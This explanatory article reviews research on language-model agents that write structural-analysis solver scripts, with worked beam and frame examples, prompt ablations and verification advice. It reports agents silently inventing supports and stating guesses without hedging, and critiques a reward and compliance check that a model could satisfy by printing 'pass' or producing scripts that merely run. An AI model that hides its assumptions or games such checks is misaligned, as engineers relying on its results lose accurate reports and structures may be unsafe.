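# Language-model agents that write engineering solver code, and how to check their results before design use

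## What is being automated when an agent writes an engineering model?

Structural analysis is the part of civil engineering that calculates how a beam, a frame or a whole building responds to loads, including the forces in each member and at the supports, and how far the structure moves. Engineers have done most of this work on computers for decades, using programs called solvers, such as the open-source OpenSees and the commercial SAP2000 and ETABS. A solver computes the response of whatever model it is given, but it cannot check whether that model describes the right building.

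Until recently, writing the model was an engineer's job. Since about 2025, researchers have been building software agents to do it. The agent starts from a problem statement, which describes the structure, its supports, loads and materials, and the results the user wants. It then writes the solver's input, runs the solver and reports the numbers. The more thinking has already gone into the problem statement, the less of the engineer's work the agent replaces.

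### The modelling chain

*Modelling process* (MacLeod and Weir, 2021), a short guide for structural engineers, describes a chain of five outcomes. The system model is the design information for the complete real structure, usually drawings and specifications. The engineering model keeps only the features that matter for the assessment. The analysis model turns those features into mathematics and data for the software. The solution is the computer's raw output, and the accepted output is the part of it that someone has assessed and approved for use.

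The worked example is a timber roof truss with diagonals of 6 mm stainless steel wire, resting on masonry walls. Each step in building the analysis model is a decision about which features of the real roof to keep or omit. The timber members become elements that can bend, the wires become elements that carry only axial force, and the walls become a pin at one end and a roller at the other. The roof load becomes point loads of 12.2 kN at each interior joint of the top chord and half that at the ends.

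Agents automate the clerical work that remains once an engineer has made the decisions. *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (Geng, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as defining the coordinates of every joint, connecting the members, then assigning supports, materials and loads to the right components, mostly by clicking through menus. For an irregular three-dimensional frame, the equivalent SAP2000 script can run to more than a thousand lines.

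| Stage | In the roof truss | Who does it when an agent is in use |
|---|---|---|
| System model | Drawings and specification | People |
| Engineering model | Elevation, connection details, loads to consider | People, who put it into the problem statement |
| Analysis model | Joints, elements, pin and roller, point loads | The agent |
| Solution | Raw forces and displacements | The solver, which the agent starts |
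| Accepted output | Results that have passed review | People, though the agent may test its own work first |

In the problem statements that Geng and colleagues give their agent, people have already made many of the modelling decisions. The statements specify wind as a sideways force of 50 kN at certain joints on one façade. They also specify that the columns are rigidly fixed at the base and that the material is linear elastic, so it springs back fully and never yields. The agent has to work out which joints receive the force, but it is not asked to judge whether 50 kN represents the wind adequately. The engineer in responsible charge, who directly controls and personally supervises the work, still has to decide whether to accept the output.

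The boundary is less clear in practice than in the table. If a problem statement omits a support condition, the agent must either ask for one or choose one. If it chooses, it makes an engineering decision that the user may never notice.

### Language models, agents and the "language-to-action bridge"

A language model is a program that is trained on text and generates new text, including computer code, by predicting what comes next. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can use tools and interact with its environment to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. In structural analysis, the tools are mainly a solver and an environment for running code. The agent writes a script, runs it, reads the output or error message, and acts on it.

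One reason to involve a solver is that a language model can make mistakes when it answers a beam question directly. In *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) first asked the language model Llama 3.3 for direct answers, and they show three that were wrong. In one, the load stood directly over a support, but the model split it equally between both supports. In another, the equations were right but the algebra was wrong. In the third, the magnitudes were correct, but the model gave a reaction as downward when it should have been upward.

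Liu and colleagues' remedy was to ask the language model for code instead of the answer. The language model would write a script for OpenSeesPy, the Python version of OpenSees, and OpenSees would do the mechanics calculations. They describe the language model in this role as a "language-to-action bridge", which turns a description in English into a calculation that runs. On their eight simple beam problems, the resulting agent was right more than 99% of the time. The peer-reviewed journal *Structure and Infrastructure Engineering* published their paper in 2026.

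They give two reasons for expecting the bridge to help. The first is that programming languages have strict rules, which narrow the range of things a language model can plausibly write. The second is that established software already does the mechanics reliably, so the language model doesn't have to. The second reason seems stronger, because a solver would not have made any of the three mistakes above. Strict syntax helps less because it only rules out invalid code, and a script that puts a support in the wrong place can still be valid Python.

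In most of the remaining errors, the script describes a different structure from the one in the problem statement. Some of these errors are hallucinations, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues define as inaccurate or misleading information that an AI system presents as factual. Liu and colleagues found that their agent occasionally added a roller at the free end of a beam, where the problem statement put no support. They think the language model defaulted to an arrangement that was more common in its training data.

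*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models learn to guess because training and testing reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty, as an exam does when a blank answer scores zero.

A language model's guesses are hard to spot because it often states them without a hedge. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of language models' wrong answers carried no hedge at all. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so hedging carries some information but is a poor basis for deciding which answers to trust. The paper's result for incomplete questions is more relevant to engineering problem statements. Of 471 answers that models attempted to questions with missing context, only 27 stated an assumption or noted the gap before answering. These questions were in ordinary language, and the percentages may not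 carry over to solver code. Code may well be worse, because a command that fixes a joint in place has no equivalent of "probably". Unless the agent adds a comment, the reader can't tell from the command that the support was a guess.

### A beam with an overhang

The example here is a straight horizontal beam 10 m long. A pin at its left end, 0 m, stops it moving horizontally or vertically but lets it rotate. A roller at 5 m stops vertical movement only. The right end is free. A 10 kN load pushes down at 9 m, and the beam's own weight is ignored. The layout comes from the benchmark of Liu and colleagues, who moved a 10 kN load along such a beam in 1 m steps.

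There are three unknown reactions (two at the pin, one at the roller) and three equations of equilibrium, so statics alone settles the answer. Nothing pushes sideways, so the horizontal reaction is zero. Taking moments about the pin gives the roller's upward force R:

R × 5 m = 10 kN × 9 m, so R = 18 kN.

The vertical forces must add up to zero. With V as the upward force at the pin:

V + 18 kN − 10 kN = 0, so V = −8 kN.

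The minus sign means that the pin pulls the beam down with 8 kN. Without that pull, the beam would tip about the roller like a seesaw. The bending moment over the roller is the load times its distance from the roller, 10 kN × 4 m = 40 kNm. The left side gives the same figure, 8 kN × 5 m. This is a hogging moment, which bends the beam convex upwards and stretches its top face. It falls linearly to zero at the pin on one side and at the load on the other, and is zero over the last metre of the beam.

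Both signs affect the design. A concrete beam needs its main reinforcement near the top over the roller, and the left support needs an anchor. An engineer who read the 8 kN as an upward force would leave out the anchor.

To get the same result from a solver, the agent has to describe the beam as a finite element model, which divides it into small pieces called elements that meet at points called nodes. Each element has a stiffness, which relates the movements of its ends to the forces there. The solver assembles these stiffnesses into a matrix K and solves K u = f, where f holds the loads and u the unknown movements of the nodes. It then uses u to calculate the reactions and the forces inside each element.

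OpenSeesPy's documentation describes a model accordingly, as a collection of elements, nodes, constraints and load patterns. For this beam a complete script is short:

```python
import openseespy.opensees as ops
ops.model('basic', '-ndm', 2, '-ndf', 3)   # 2D, 3 movements per node
E, A, I = 200e6, 0.01, 1e-4                # kN/m2, m2, m4

# nodes
for tag, x in [(1, 0.0), (2, 5.0), (3, 9.0), (4, 10.0)]:
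    ops.node(tag, x, 0.0)

# supports
ops.fix(1, 1, 1, 0)                        # pin at 0 m
ops.fix(2, 0, 1, 0)                        # roller at 5 m

# elements
ops.geomTransf('Linear', 1)
for tag in (1, 2, 3):
    ops.element('elasticBeamColumn', tag, tag, tag + 1, A, E, I, 1)

# load
ops.timeSeries('Linear', 1)
ops.pattern('Plain', 1, 1)
ops.load(3, 0.0, -10.0, 0.0)               # 10 kN down at 9 m

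# analysis
ops.constraints('Plain'); ops.numberer('RCM'); ops.system('BandGeneral')
ops.integrator('LoadControl', 1.0); ops.algorithm('Linear')
ops.analysis('Static'); ops.analyze(1)

# requested outputs
ops.reactions()
print(ops.nodeReaction(1), ops.nodeReaction(2), ops.eleForce(1))
```

The support lines deserve the most careful reading. In OpenSees' *fix Command* documentation, 1 means fixed and 0 means free. The three digits after the node number stand for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, so a pin is 1, 1, 0 and a roller is 0, 1, 0. The roller that Liu and colleagues' agent sometimes invented would add only one line here, `ops.fix(4, 0, 1, 0)`, and the script would still run.

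Of the stiffness inputs, E describes the material, and A and I describe the cross-section. The figures above would suit a steel beam. These inputs do not affect the reactions, which follow from equilibrium, but they determine how far the beam moves. The load point sinks by 480/(EI) metres, or 24 mm with these figures. OpenSees does not track units. If the script had given E in newtons per square metre and left the load in kilonewtons, the reactions would still have been 18 and −8, but the deflection would have been a thousand times too small.

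### Verification and validation

Engineers verify and validate a model like this separately. *What is Verification and Validation?*, a leaflet from ASME (the American mechanical engineers' society) and NAFEMS (an international association for engineering simulation), gives the usual definitions. Verification determines whether the computational model accurately represents the underlying mathematical model and its solution, while validation determines how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025) splits verification into testing that the program implements the mathematics correctly and estimating the numerical error in a particular result.

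An invented roller support fits neither of those categories, because it is not a bug in OpenSees and refining the calculation will not remove it. MacLeod and Weir use "verification" more broadly to mean trying to ensure that the model has been correctly implemented, which includes checking the input data. Their definition is useful for an agent's work because the agent writes the inputs.

Their roof truss illustrates both verification and validation. For verification, they added up the vertical reactions in the computer output and got 85.3999 kN, which matches the 85.4 kN load they had meant to apply. For validation, they reviewed the model's assumptions and found that it wrongly let the diagonals carry compression. In the results, the two diagonals of each panel carried roughly equal and opposite forces, about 30 kN in the panels next to the supports. But the diagonals were 6 mm wires, which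 would go slack rather than carry 30 kN of compression. The model had passed its equilibrium and symmetry checks, and its solution was correct for a truss with stiff diagonals, but the drawings showed a truss with wire diagonals.

People made both kinds of mistake long before language models wrote solver code. Borthwick, Carpenter and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of understanding computer analyses in civil engineering*, describe the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut, whose roof collapsed after heavy snow in January 1978. The software had not properly accounted for joints where the forces did not meet at a single point, which was a failure of validation. MacLeod and Weir judged a similar simplification harmless for their truss, so whether the assumption is safe depends on the structure. The loss of the offshore platform Sleipner A, which sank off Norway in August 1991, is closer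 to a failure of verification. The finite element analysis contained a major error in an element under shear, and according to Borthwick and colleagues, a few lines of hand calculation would have exposed the missing reinforcement.

The overhang beam also has a validation problem. The script above is correct, and OpenSees will return 18 kN and −8 kN. But `ops.fix` stops the left end from moving up or down, and many real beams simply rest on a wall, which can push up on the beam but cannot pull it down. The beam's own weight would not hold the left end down either, because it balances about the roller at mid-length. If the real left end has no anchor, the beam will tip over.

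## How does one agent turn a problem statement into code that runs?

The beam agent of Liu and colleagues starts with a user's description of a beam in English. The agent inserts the description into a long prepared prompt, sends the whole text to the language model Llama 3.3 70B, and gets back a script much like the one above for the overhang beam. It then runs the script in OpenSees and draws the model and its force diagrams with the plotting package OpsVis. The workflow Liu and colleagues describe has no step that returns error messages to the language model for another attempt, so the agent depends almost entirely on its prompt.

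### The five-part prompt

The prompt has these parts:

1. A role. The language model is to act as a structural engineering expert who analyses beams with OpenSeesPy.
2. A chain of thought, meaning instructions to reason in steps before writing code. The language model first identifies the geometry, supports, loads and wanted results, then outlines the order in which the script should build the model.
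3. A complete example, which is a simple beam problem together with the reasoning and the working script that solve it.
4. Function usage examples. These are short tutorials on the OpenSeesPy commands for elements, supports and loads, followed by three worked cases in which a point load falls inside a distributed load.
5. Fixed constraints, which are blocks of code that the language model must copy unchanged so that the later steps still work.

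The worked cases in the fourth part address point loads that fall within a distributed load, which Llama 3.3 often handled incorrectly without help. A script usually applies a point load at a node. If a distributed load runs from 1 m to 2 m and a point load sits at 1.5 m, the script needs nodes at all three positions and must apply the distributed load to both elements between them.

### What the beam experiment measured

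Liu and colleagues tested eight problems, combining each of two 10 m beams with four load arrangements. The first beam was simply supported, with a pin at one end and a roller at the other, and the second was the overhang beam, with its roller at mid-length. The loads were a 10 kN point load, a 10 kN/m load over 1 m, and a point load combined with a 10 kN/m load over either 1 m or the full length. The researchers moved the load along the beam in 1 m steps and ran every position 500 times, asking each time for the size and direction of the support reactions.

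They defined reliability as the share of correct runs at one load position:

Reliability = N_correct / N_total, with N_total = 500.

Robustness describes how steady the reliability is as the load moves. With R̄ as the mean reliability over the positions and σ_R as its standard deviation:

Robustness = 1 / (1 + σ_R / R̄).

A robustness of 1 means that reliability never changes, even if it is low. A system that was right 10% of the time at every position would score 1.

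To get direct answers, without code, the researchers tried several wordings of the question and kept the one that worked best. On the simply supported beam, Llama 3.3's reliability then averaged 93.6% for the short distributed load and 87.1% for the point load. When the point load was combined with a distributed load, the average was 75.8% for the full-length load and 73.1% for the short one. Reliability dropped sharply when the load was over a support. On the overhang beam, it also dropped sharply once the load moved past the roller, and it was below 10% in the worst case, a point load combined with a full-length distributed load.

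With the five-part prompt and OpenSees, reliability was above 99.0% and robustness above 0.996 throughout. Most of the few remaining errors were supports that were not in the problem statement or loads spread over the wrong length.

Liu and colleagues then tried three beams that differed from the benchmark: an overhang beam with upward loads, a beam with its roller at 7 m, and a cantilever, which is fixed at one end and free at the other. The agent got none of 500 runs wrong on the first beam, one on the second and two on the third. These are good scores for a language model from 2024, but an engineering student can solve these problems by hand in a few minutes.

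### Which parts of the prompt matter

Liu and colleagues ran an ablation to find out what each part of the prompt contributed. They removed one part at a time and repeated the three extra problems, again with 500 runs each.

| Prompt | Overhang, upward loads | Overhang, roller at 7 m | Cantilever | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five parts | 100% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 0.998 |
| No chain of thought | 100% | 99.8% | 78.4% | 0.882 |
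| No complete example | 0% | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| No function usage examples | 2.6% | 29.6% | 62.3% | 0.513 |
| No fixed constraints | 93.6% | 97.0% | 55.6% | 0.781 |

The complete example mattered most. Without it, all 1,500 runs failed because the scripts had missing or misordered sections and would not execute. Robustness is undefined for these runs because their mean reliability is zero.

Removing the function usage examples did almost as much damage. Most of the resulting errors came from misplaced nodes and wrongly applied loads. These errors are more worrying than a crash, which a user notices at once, because a script with a load in the wrong place may still run and return believable numbers.

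The chain of thought made no difference on the overhang beams but a large difference on the cantilever. The prompt contained no cantilever example, so step-by-step reasoning seems to help most when the language model has no close example to copy. Liu and colleagues told the language model that it was an expert in every test, so their results do not show whether doing so has any effect.

### Does writing code explain the improvement?

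The ablation suggests that the strict syntax of code, one of Liu and colleagues' two reasons for preferring it, is not the main cause. Without the complete example, Llama 3.3 still had to follow Python's syntax, but none of its scripts worked. Asking for code clearly wasn't enough. The model had answered most of the simply supported problems correctly in plain English, though that comparison is rough because the beams were different.

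The main comparison also gave the language model many worked examples when it wrote OpenSees code but none when it answered directly. A fairer test would have included worked hand calculations in the prompt for direct answers. Another would have let the model do the arithmetic in a few lines of ordinary Python, without a finite element solver. Without such tests, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from OpenSees and how much from the examples.

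The evidence is better for their other reason, that the solver handles the mechanics. Direct answers got worse when the load moved onto a support or past the roller, where the reasoning is less familiar and a reaction can change direction. In a script, moving the load changes little more than a coordinate, and OpenSees solves the same equations as before. The agent's reliability stayed flat wherever the load was placed, as one would expect if the solver was handling the mechanics.

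*SciML Agents* similarly proposes that language models solve differential equations by writing code that draws on decades of numerical algorithms. Some equations are "stiff", meaning ordinary methods need impractically small steps to solve them. One of the paper's test sets contains equations that look stiff, but some algebra shows that they aren't. The language model has to work this out before it chooses a method, because the solver can't do it.

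### Generating the script in stages

A frame with several storeys has many more nodes and members than a beam, so its script is longer, and long scripts written in one pass tend to contain more mistakes. Liang, Talebi Kalaleh and Mei (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis*, therefore called the language model three times for each problem. The model first extracted the material and section properties, then wrote the nodes, members, supports and loads, and finally wrote the plotting commands. If something failed, the researchers could see which stage had produced the faulty code.

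The prompt contained one worked example, a frame with one bay and one storey, and rules for things an engineer sees at a glance. For instance, the left side of a structure consists of the nodes with the smallest x-coordinate. If the description mentions five columns, the script must define five vertical members.

One of the rules concerns the sign of a distributed load. OpenSees measures such a load relative to the member's own axes, which depend on the end that the script lists first. If the script lists the left end of one girder first and the right end of the next, the same −10 kN/m pushes down on one and up on the other. On a frame with two cantilever beams, GPT-4o applied the load correctly in seven of ten runs without this rule and in all ten with it. On an asymmetrical frame, the number of correct runs rose from five in ten to eight with the full set of rules. With only ten runs, a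 difference of three could be due to chance. Liang and colleagues also saw the model repeat mistakes that a rule explicitly addressed, and they warn that too many rules can confuse it.

Their benchmark had 20 word problems about two-dimensional frames, and they counted a problem as solved if at least one of three attempts was right. GPT-4o solved all 20, GPT-4 solved 17, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 16 and Llama 3.3 solved 6. The same Llama 3.3 exceeded 99% in the beam agent, so we can infer little from that beam score about how the model would do on other structures.

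The agent's expected accuracy on a single run is lower than the headline figure. Liang and colleagues ran GPT-4o five times on each of 20 problems. It was right all five times on only 9 problems, three or four times on 8, and twice on the other 3, which were all asymmetrical frames, so between 75 and 83 of the 100 runs were correct.

Staging seems sensible, but these experiments do not test it. They varied the language model and the rules, not the number of stages.

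### Training a language model for the task

The designs so far put everything the language model needs into the prompt. The alternative is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task to change its internal parameters, or weights.

In *Rethinking Scientific Modeling*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small language models, with 7 to 8 billion weights each, to write OpenSeesPy models of reinforced concrete buildings. About 3,800 of their 10,912 training samples teach individual OpenSeesPy commands, about 3,100 are whole programs of around 600 lines, and about 3,500 explain real execution errors and how to fix them. The remaining 512 are programs that scored above 90 out of 100 on automatic checks.

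The language models first learned to imitate the sample programs. Reinforcement learning followed: the language model wrote a group of programs for the same request, a scoring routine rated each one, and training made programs like the above-average ones more likely. The score was

R = 0.05 r_format + 0.25 r_completeness + 0.70 r_execution.

The completeness term checks that the script contains the expected kinds of command. The execution term gives partial credit to a script that crashes, based on how far it got. If the script finishes, the credit depends on the building's fundamental period, the time it takes to sway once back and forth in its slowest mode. A period within 10% of the reference earns 1.0, within 20% earns 0.9, within 40% earns 0.8, and anything else earns 0.7.

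This scale is generous. A script that runs but gives a wildly wrong period can still score 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.79 out of 1, so only about a fifth of the reward depends on getting the period right.

Jiang and colleagues then tested the language models on 128 buildings. Under their strictest measure, a model passed if at least one of five scripts ran, gave a period within 30% of the reference and printed a statement that the design complied with the rules. Fine-tuning raised the pass rate from below 1% to between 69% and 75%. The best general-purpose language model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, reached 18%.

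The gain is large, but there are several reasons to be careful with it:

- A tolerance of 30% on the period is wide. For a given mass, stiffness varies with the inverse square of the period, so a building whose period is 30% too short is about twice as stiff as it should be.
- The compliance check looks for words such as "pass" or "satisfy" in the output. It does not check the design.
- The evaluation reads the period from the printed output by fixed rules, so some of the gain may come from learning to print results in the expected form.
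- The strict scores of all three fine-tuned language models are slightly higher than their scores for the period alone. Under the stated definitions that should be impossible, because every strict pass is also a period pass.

In *ALL-FEM*, Deotale, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) checked correctness more closely. Their language models write scripts for FEniCS, an open-source finite element library in which the user states the governing equations directly. They collected 503 scripts from tutorials, course notes and their own work, then had other language models generate 700 more. They discarded the generated scripts that would not run, and experts reviewed the rest, leaving 501.

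They fine-tuned with a method called low-rank adaptation, which leaves each original weight matrix W₀ alone and learns a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) B A.

B and A are thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension, and α sets the strength of the correction. Deotale and colleagues used r = 8. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, but its B and A together would have only 65,536. This smaller number makes fine-tuning affordable for a university group.

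Unlike the beam agent, their basic system also has a second program that runs the script and returns any error message, which the language model uses to revise the script until it runs. On 39 test problems in solid mechanics, fluid flow and combinations of the two, Llama 3.3 solved none before fine-tuning and eight afterwards. GPT-OSS 120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, went from 23 to 28. Switching to the better language model therefore helped more than fine-tuning the weaker one. Deotale and colleagues also report that their system beat GPT-5 Thinking, but they did not give GPT-5 the error messages, so the comparison favours their system.

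In one of Deotale and colleagues' problems, the fine-tuned model avoided an error that the loop couldn't detect. The task was to simulate stretching a thin steel plate by a set distance. The original Llama 3.3 wrote equations for plane strain, in which the thickness can't change, while the fine-tuned version correctly used plane stress, in which it can. The original model's script ran, so the loop had nothing to correct. Its displacement plot looked identical to the reference because the problem had fixed how far the ends moved, but the stresses over most of the plate would have been about 10% too high. Deotale and colleagues found the error only by comparing the code with their reference code.

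Fine-tuning may not be worth the trouble for most users. *PDE-Agents* (2026) reports 97.8% final success using open language models and repeated self-correction, without fine-tuning, although it covers a much narrower range of physics than ALL-FEM. General-purpose language models have also improved quickly. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh and Shor, 2025) sets 33 programming tasks from a first graduate course in computational mechanics. Gemini 3 Pro solved 30 of them at least once in five attempts, and 26 in all five. An engineering office can move a good prompt to a newer language model fairly easily, but it would have to repeat the fine-tuning.

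### When the problem statement is incomplete

All of these tests, including newer ones, start from a problem statement that contains what the agent needs. For example, *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) asks for finite element code "from a detailed specification". Real requests often leave out some of the information the agent needs.

Suppose a user describes the overhang beam but forgets to say where the roller is. An agent that assumes the most common arrangement will put it at the right end, 10 m from the pin. The calculated reactions are then 9 kN at the roller and 1 kN at the pin, both upward, when they should be 18 kN upward at the roller and 8 kN downward at the pin. Both pairs add up to 10 kN upward, so an equilibrium check passes either way, but the incorrect result doesn't show that the left support needs an anchor.

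*Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support and Visualization for LLM-Assisted Structural Simulations*, a master's thesis (Yarmohamadi, 2025), describes an assistant that asks the user instead of guessing. It uses the open-source solver Code_Aster and handles only two cases: a simply supported beam with a load at mid-span, and a cantilever with a load at its tip. The language model extracts values from the conversation, and ordinary programs use them to write the input files, so the model writes no solver code. This prevents the model from inventing a support, but every new type of structure needs new programming.

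The assistant needs eight values before it can run: the beam's length, the number of elements, three material properties, the height and width of the cross-section, and the load. It asks for any that are missing and may use defaults only if the user requests them. If the user doesn't know a material property or a standard section, the assistant looks it up, gives the source and waits for approval. It then lists all the settings with their units and asks the user to confirm them. Each confirmation allows one run.

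Yarmohamadi tried the assistant on several awkward requests:

- When the user left out the cross-section, it offered sections from a catalogue and waited for a choice.
- When the user gave a length of "4000" and a load of "15000" without units, it asked for the units.
- When the user asked for a beam fixed at both ends, it said that it could not analyse one and did not run anything.

The system's own author ran these demonstrations, and some of the case reports still contain placeholder text, so they do not show how often the assistant would behave this well. They do show three things an agent should do: ask when information is missing, ask again when a value has more than one plausible meaning, and stop when it can't model what the user wants. Substituting the nearest structure it can handle would be the worst choice, because the results would look normal.

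Yarmohamadi enforces the confirmation in two ways. The prompt forbids the language model to run the analysis without it, and the function that starts the run has a `confirm` setting that is false by default. The second safeguard is a good idea because it doesn't rely on the model following instructions, but it is fully independent only if the model can't set `confirm` to true itself. A button that only the user can press would be safer.

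An example in the thesis also shows why confirmation matters. In the first test case, the user asks for a load of 1,500 N, but the published results are for 15,000 N, with a reaction of 7,500 N at each end. Later cases use 15,000 N, so this may just be a typing error in the thesis. But the assistant's verification step would not have caught a real mistake like this. It compares Code_Aster with OpenSees and a hand formula, which both take their inputs from the Code_Aster files, so all three would use the same wrong load. A user who read the summary before the run could have noticed the extra zero.

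If the agent asks about everything every time, though, many of its questions will be pointless, and users will probably start confirming without reading. It seems better to ask only about gaps that could change the requested results, and to list the remaining assumptions in the summary. For example, the agent needs to know what the overhang beam is made of to find its deflection, but not to find its reactions.

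For the overhang beam, such a summary might look like this:

| Item | In the model | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Left support | Pin at 0 m | Problem statement |
| Second support | Roller at 5 m | User's answer to a question |
| Right end | Free | Agent's assumption |
| Load | 10 kN downward at 9 m | Problem statement |
| Self-weight | Ignored | Agent's assumption |

The last column is the important one because it shows which lines need the most attention. The user should request it in the prompt, because *Wrong with Confidence* found that language models rarely state their assumptions unprompted.

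Confirmation is harder to get right when the language model writes the solver code, as in the beam agent. In Yarmohamadi's assistant, fixed programs turn the confirmed values into input files, but in the beam agent, a user could confirm a free right end and the language model could still add a roller there when it writes the script. The agent should therefore write the script first, then build the summary from the supports and loads that the script defines. The user can also check a drawing. OpsVis draws the supports from the finished model, so an extra roller would appear in the picture, and the user could reject the model before relying on its results.

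## Why divide the work among several agents?

A beam agent can write its script in one pass because all the nodes lie on one line. A building frame has nodes on many levels, and most of them belong to more than one part of the structure. Researchers have therefore split the job among several agents, each with its own prompt and a narrow task. In most of these systems, an "agent" is little more than one call to a language model with a fixed role, so the division resembles the staged prompts of Liang and colleagues more than it resembles a team of engineers.

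### Why frames are harder than beams

A plane frame consists of columns and horizontal girders, and a bay is the space between two neighbouring column lines. Adjacent bays share a column, so the script must define the nodes on that column only once. If it defines them twice, the two bays touch in a drawing but do not act together structurally.

In *A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 20 plane frames. They name each frame by the number of storeys in each bay, so a 3-2-3 frame has three storeys in the first bay, two in the second and three in the third. Five of the frames have three bays and the other fifteen have five. Every frame has fixed column bases, a downward load of 10 kN/m on each girder, and a 50 kN load pushing right at the top of each storey on the left side.

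The researchers first gave Llama 3.3 the descriptions alone, without rules or a worked example. All 200 scripts (ten per frame) stopped with syntax errors. When they corrected the syntax by hand, the geometry was wrong too. One script had diagonal members like a truss, and another modelled each bay as a separate structure with no shared nodes. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the syntax much better. Of its scripts, 88.5% ran but only 37% were correct, so roughly half ran but modelled the wrong frame.

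GPT-4o scored 0% on the same test, although it had done well on Liang and colleagues' frames when the prompt included rules and a worked example. The problems differ, but the 0% score is probably due largely to the lack of such guidance in this test's prompt.

The more steps it takes to build a model, the more likely the model is to contain an error. If each step is right with probability p, and errors are independent, then all n steps are right with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99, that is 82% for 20 steps and 37% for 100. Real errors are not independent, and some steps are harder than others, but the formula shows why a method that works on beams can fail on buildings, which take more steps to model.

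### One frame through the pipeline

Geng, Liu and colleagues redesigned the system in March 2026 (*A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models*). A user might, for example, give it a 3-2-3 frame with bays 6 m wide and storeys 5, 4 and 5 m high.

A problem analysis agent extracts the dimensions, supports, materials and loads into a JSON record. A planning agent then lists the construction steps in a fixed order, from the left bay to the right and from the bottom up. There is one step for each storey of each bay, so this frame needs eight. The agent gives every step one of five types, and the type determines what the later agents must add:

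| Type of step | New nodes | New elements | Times used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| First storey of the first bay | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Higher storey of the first bay | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| First storey of a later bay | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Higher storey of a later bay, no higher than the bay to its left | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Higher storey of a later bay, above the bay to its left | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The finished frame has 16 nodes and 20 elements. The last step adds the third storey of the third bay, which rises above the second bay. The column line between the two bays has no node yet at 14 m, so this step must add both upper corners, whereas the previous step added only the right-hand one.

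A node agent and an element agent work through the plan in parallel. For the last step, their output would look like this, slightly simplified:

```json
"Nodes":    [{"ID": 15, "x": 12, "y": 14},
             {"ID": 16, "x": 18, "y": 14}],
"Elements": [{"ID": 18, "Coord_i": [12, 9],  "Coord_j": [12, 14]},
             {"ID": 19, "Coord_i": [18, 9],  "Coord_j": [18, 14]},
             {"ID": 20, "Coord_i": [12, 14], "Coord_j": [18, 14]}]
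```

The element agent writes the coordinates of each element's ends instead of node numbers, so it does not have to keep track of the numbering. An ordinary Python function then looks up the node number for each end. In this frame, for instance, (12, 9) is node 11.

A load agent then attaches the 50 kN forces to the three nodes on the left side above the base, and the 10 kN/m load to the eight girders. Another Python program merges everything into one JSON file. Two translation agents turn the file into an OpenSeesPy script, one writing the geometry and the other adding the loads and analysis settings. OpenSees then runs the script.

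The pipeline has two automatic checkpoints. The first runs after planning and compares the number of bays and steps with the problem analysis. The second runs after the geometry stage and uses Python functions to look for duplicate nodes, duplicate elements, element ends with no node, and nodes that no element uses. If either checkpoint finds a fault, the agents before it try again, up to five times.

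### What an engineer can see in the intermediate file

The merged JSON file is a good place for an engineer to inspect the model before any solver code exists. It lists the structure in plain terms, with descriptions such as "left column". For the 3-2-3 frame, the engineer can count four fixed supports, eight loaded girders and three sideways forces. The loads should add up to 8 × 6 m × 10 kN/m = 480 kN downward and 150 kN to the right. A short program could do the same counting.

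The geometry checkpoint tests only whether the file is consistent with itself. If the problem analysis agent reads a 6 m bay as 8 m, every later agent will use 8 m and the checkpoint will find nothing wrong. The checkpoint is better at catching slips by a single agent. In one test with storey heights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 m, Llama 3.3 placed the top three floors at 13, 16 and 18 m instead of 12, 14 and 15 m. The element agent calculates its own coordinates, so such a slip should leave some element ends without a node, unless both agents make the same mistake.

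A correct JSON file also doesn't guarantee a correct script. Geng and colleagues found a case in which the file was right, but the translation agent added a duplicate element when it wrote the code. So the reviewer still has to look at the finished model in the solver.

### What each redesign changed

Four versions of the system appeared in nine months. The researchers ran every frame ten times.

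| Version | Language models | Test | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Llama 3.3 | 20 plane frames in OpenSees | 91% |
| March 2026 | GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 | The same 20 frames in OpenSees | 99% |
| April 2026 | GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 | The same 20 frames in OpenSees, SAP2000 and ETABS | 98%, 100% and 99% |
| June 2026 | GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 | 10 three-dimensional frames in SAP2000 | 90% |

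The October 2025 version already assigned geometry and code to separate agents. Its accuracy exceeded 80% on most frames and reached 100% on those with three bays, but fell to 60% on the 2-3-1-4-5 frame. To test the separation, Geng and colleagues merged the two jobs into one agent with the same rules and code template. Accuracy on three frames dropped from 100% to 0%.

The result is dramatic, but the test was very small. The merged agent's scripts ran, and its typical mistake was to leave out the upper-left node when a bay rose above its neighbour. All three test frames have such a bay, so this one mistake could account for most or all of the failures. A clearer rule might have prevented this mistake without a second agent.

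The March 2026 version was right in all ten runs on 18 frames and in nine of ten on the other two, or 99% overall. The researchers had changed both the architecture and the language models. They gave the reasoning tasks to GPT-OSS 120B and kept Llama 3.3, in its Turbo variant, for loads and translation. The new architecture scored 79% with Llama 3.3 alone, below the old architecture's 91%, and 90% with GPT-OSS alone. Matching each model to the tasks it does well clearly helped, since neither model came close to 99% alone. But the researchers did not run the old architecture with GPT-OSS, so we cannot separate the effect of the design from the effect of the better model.

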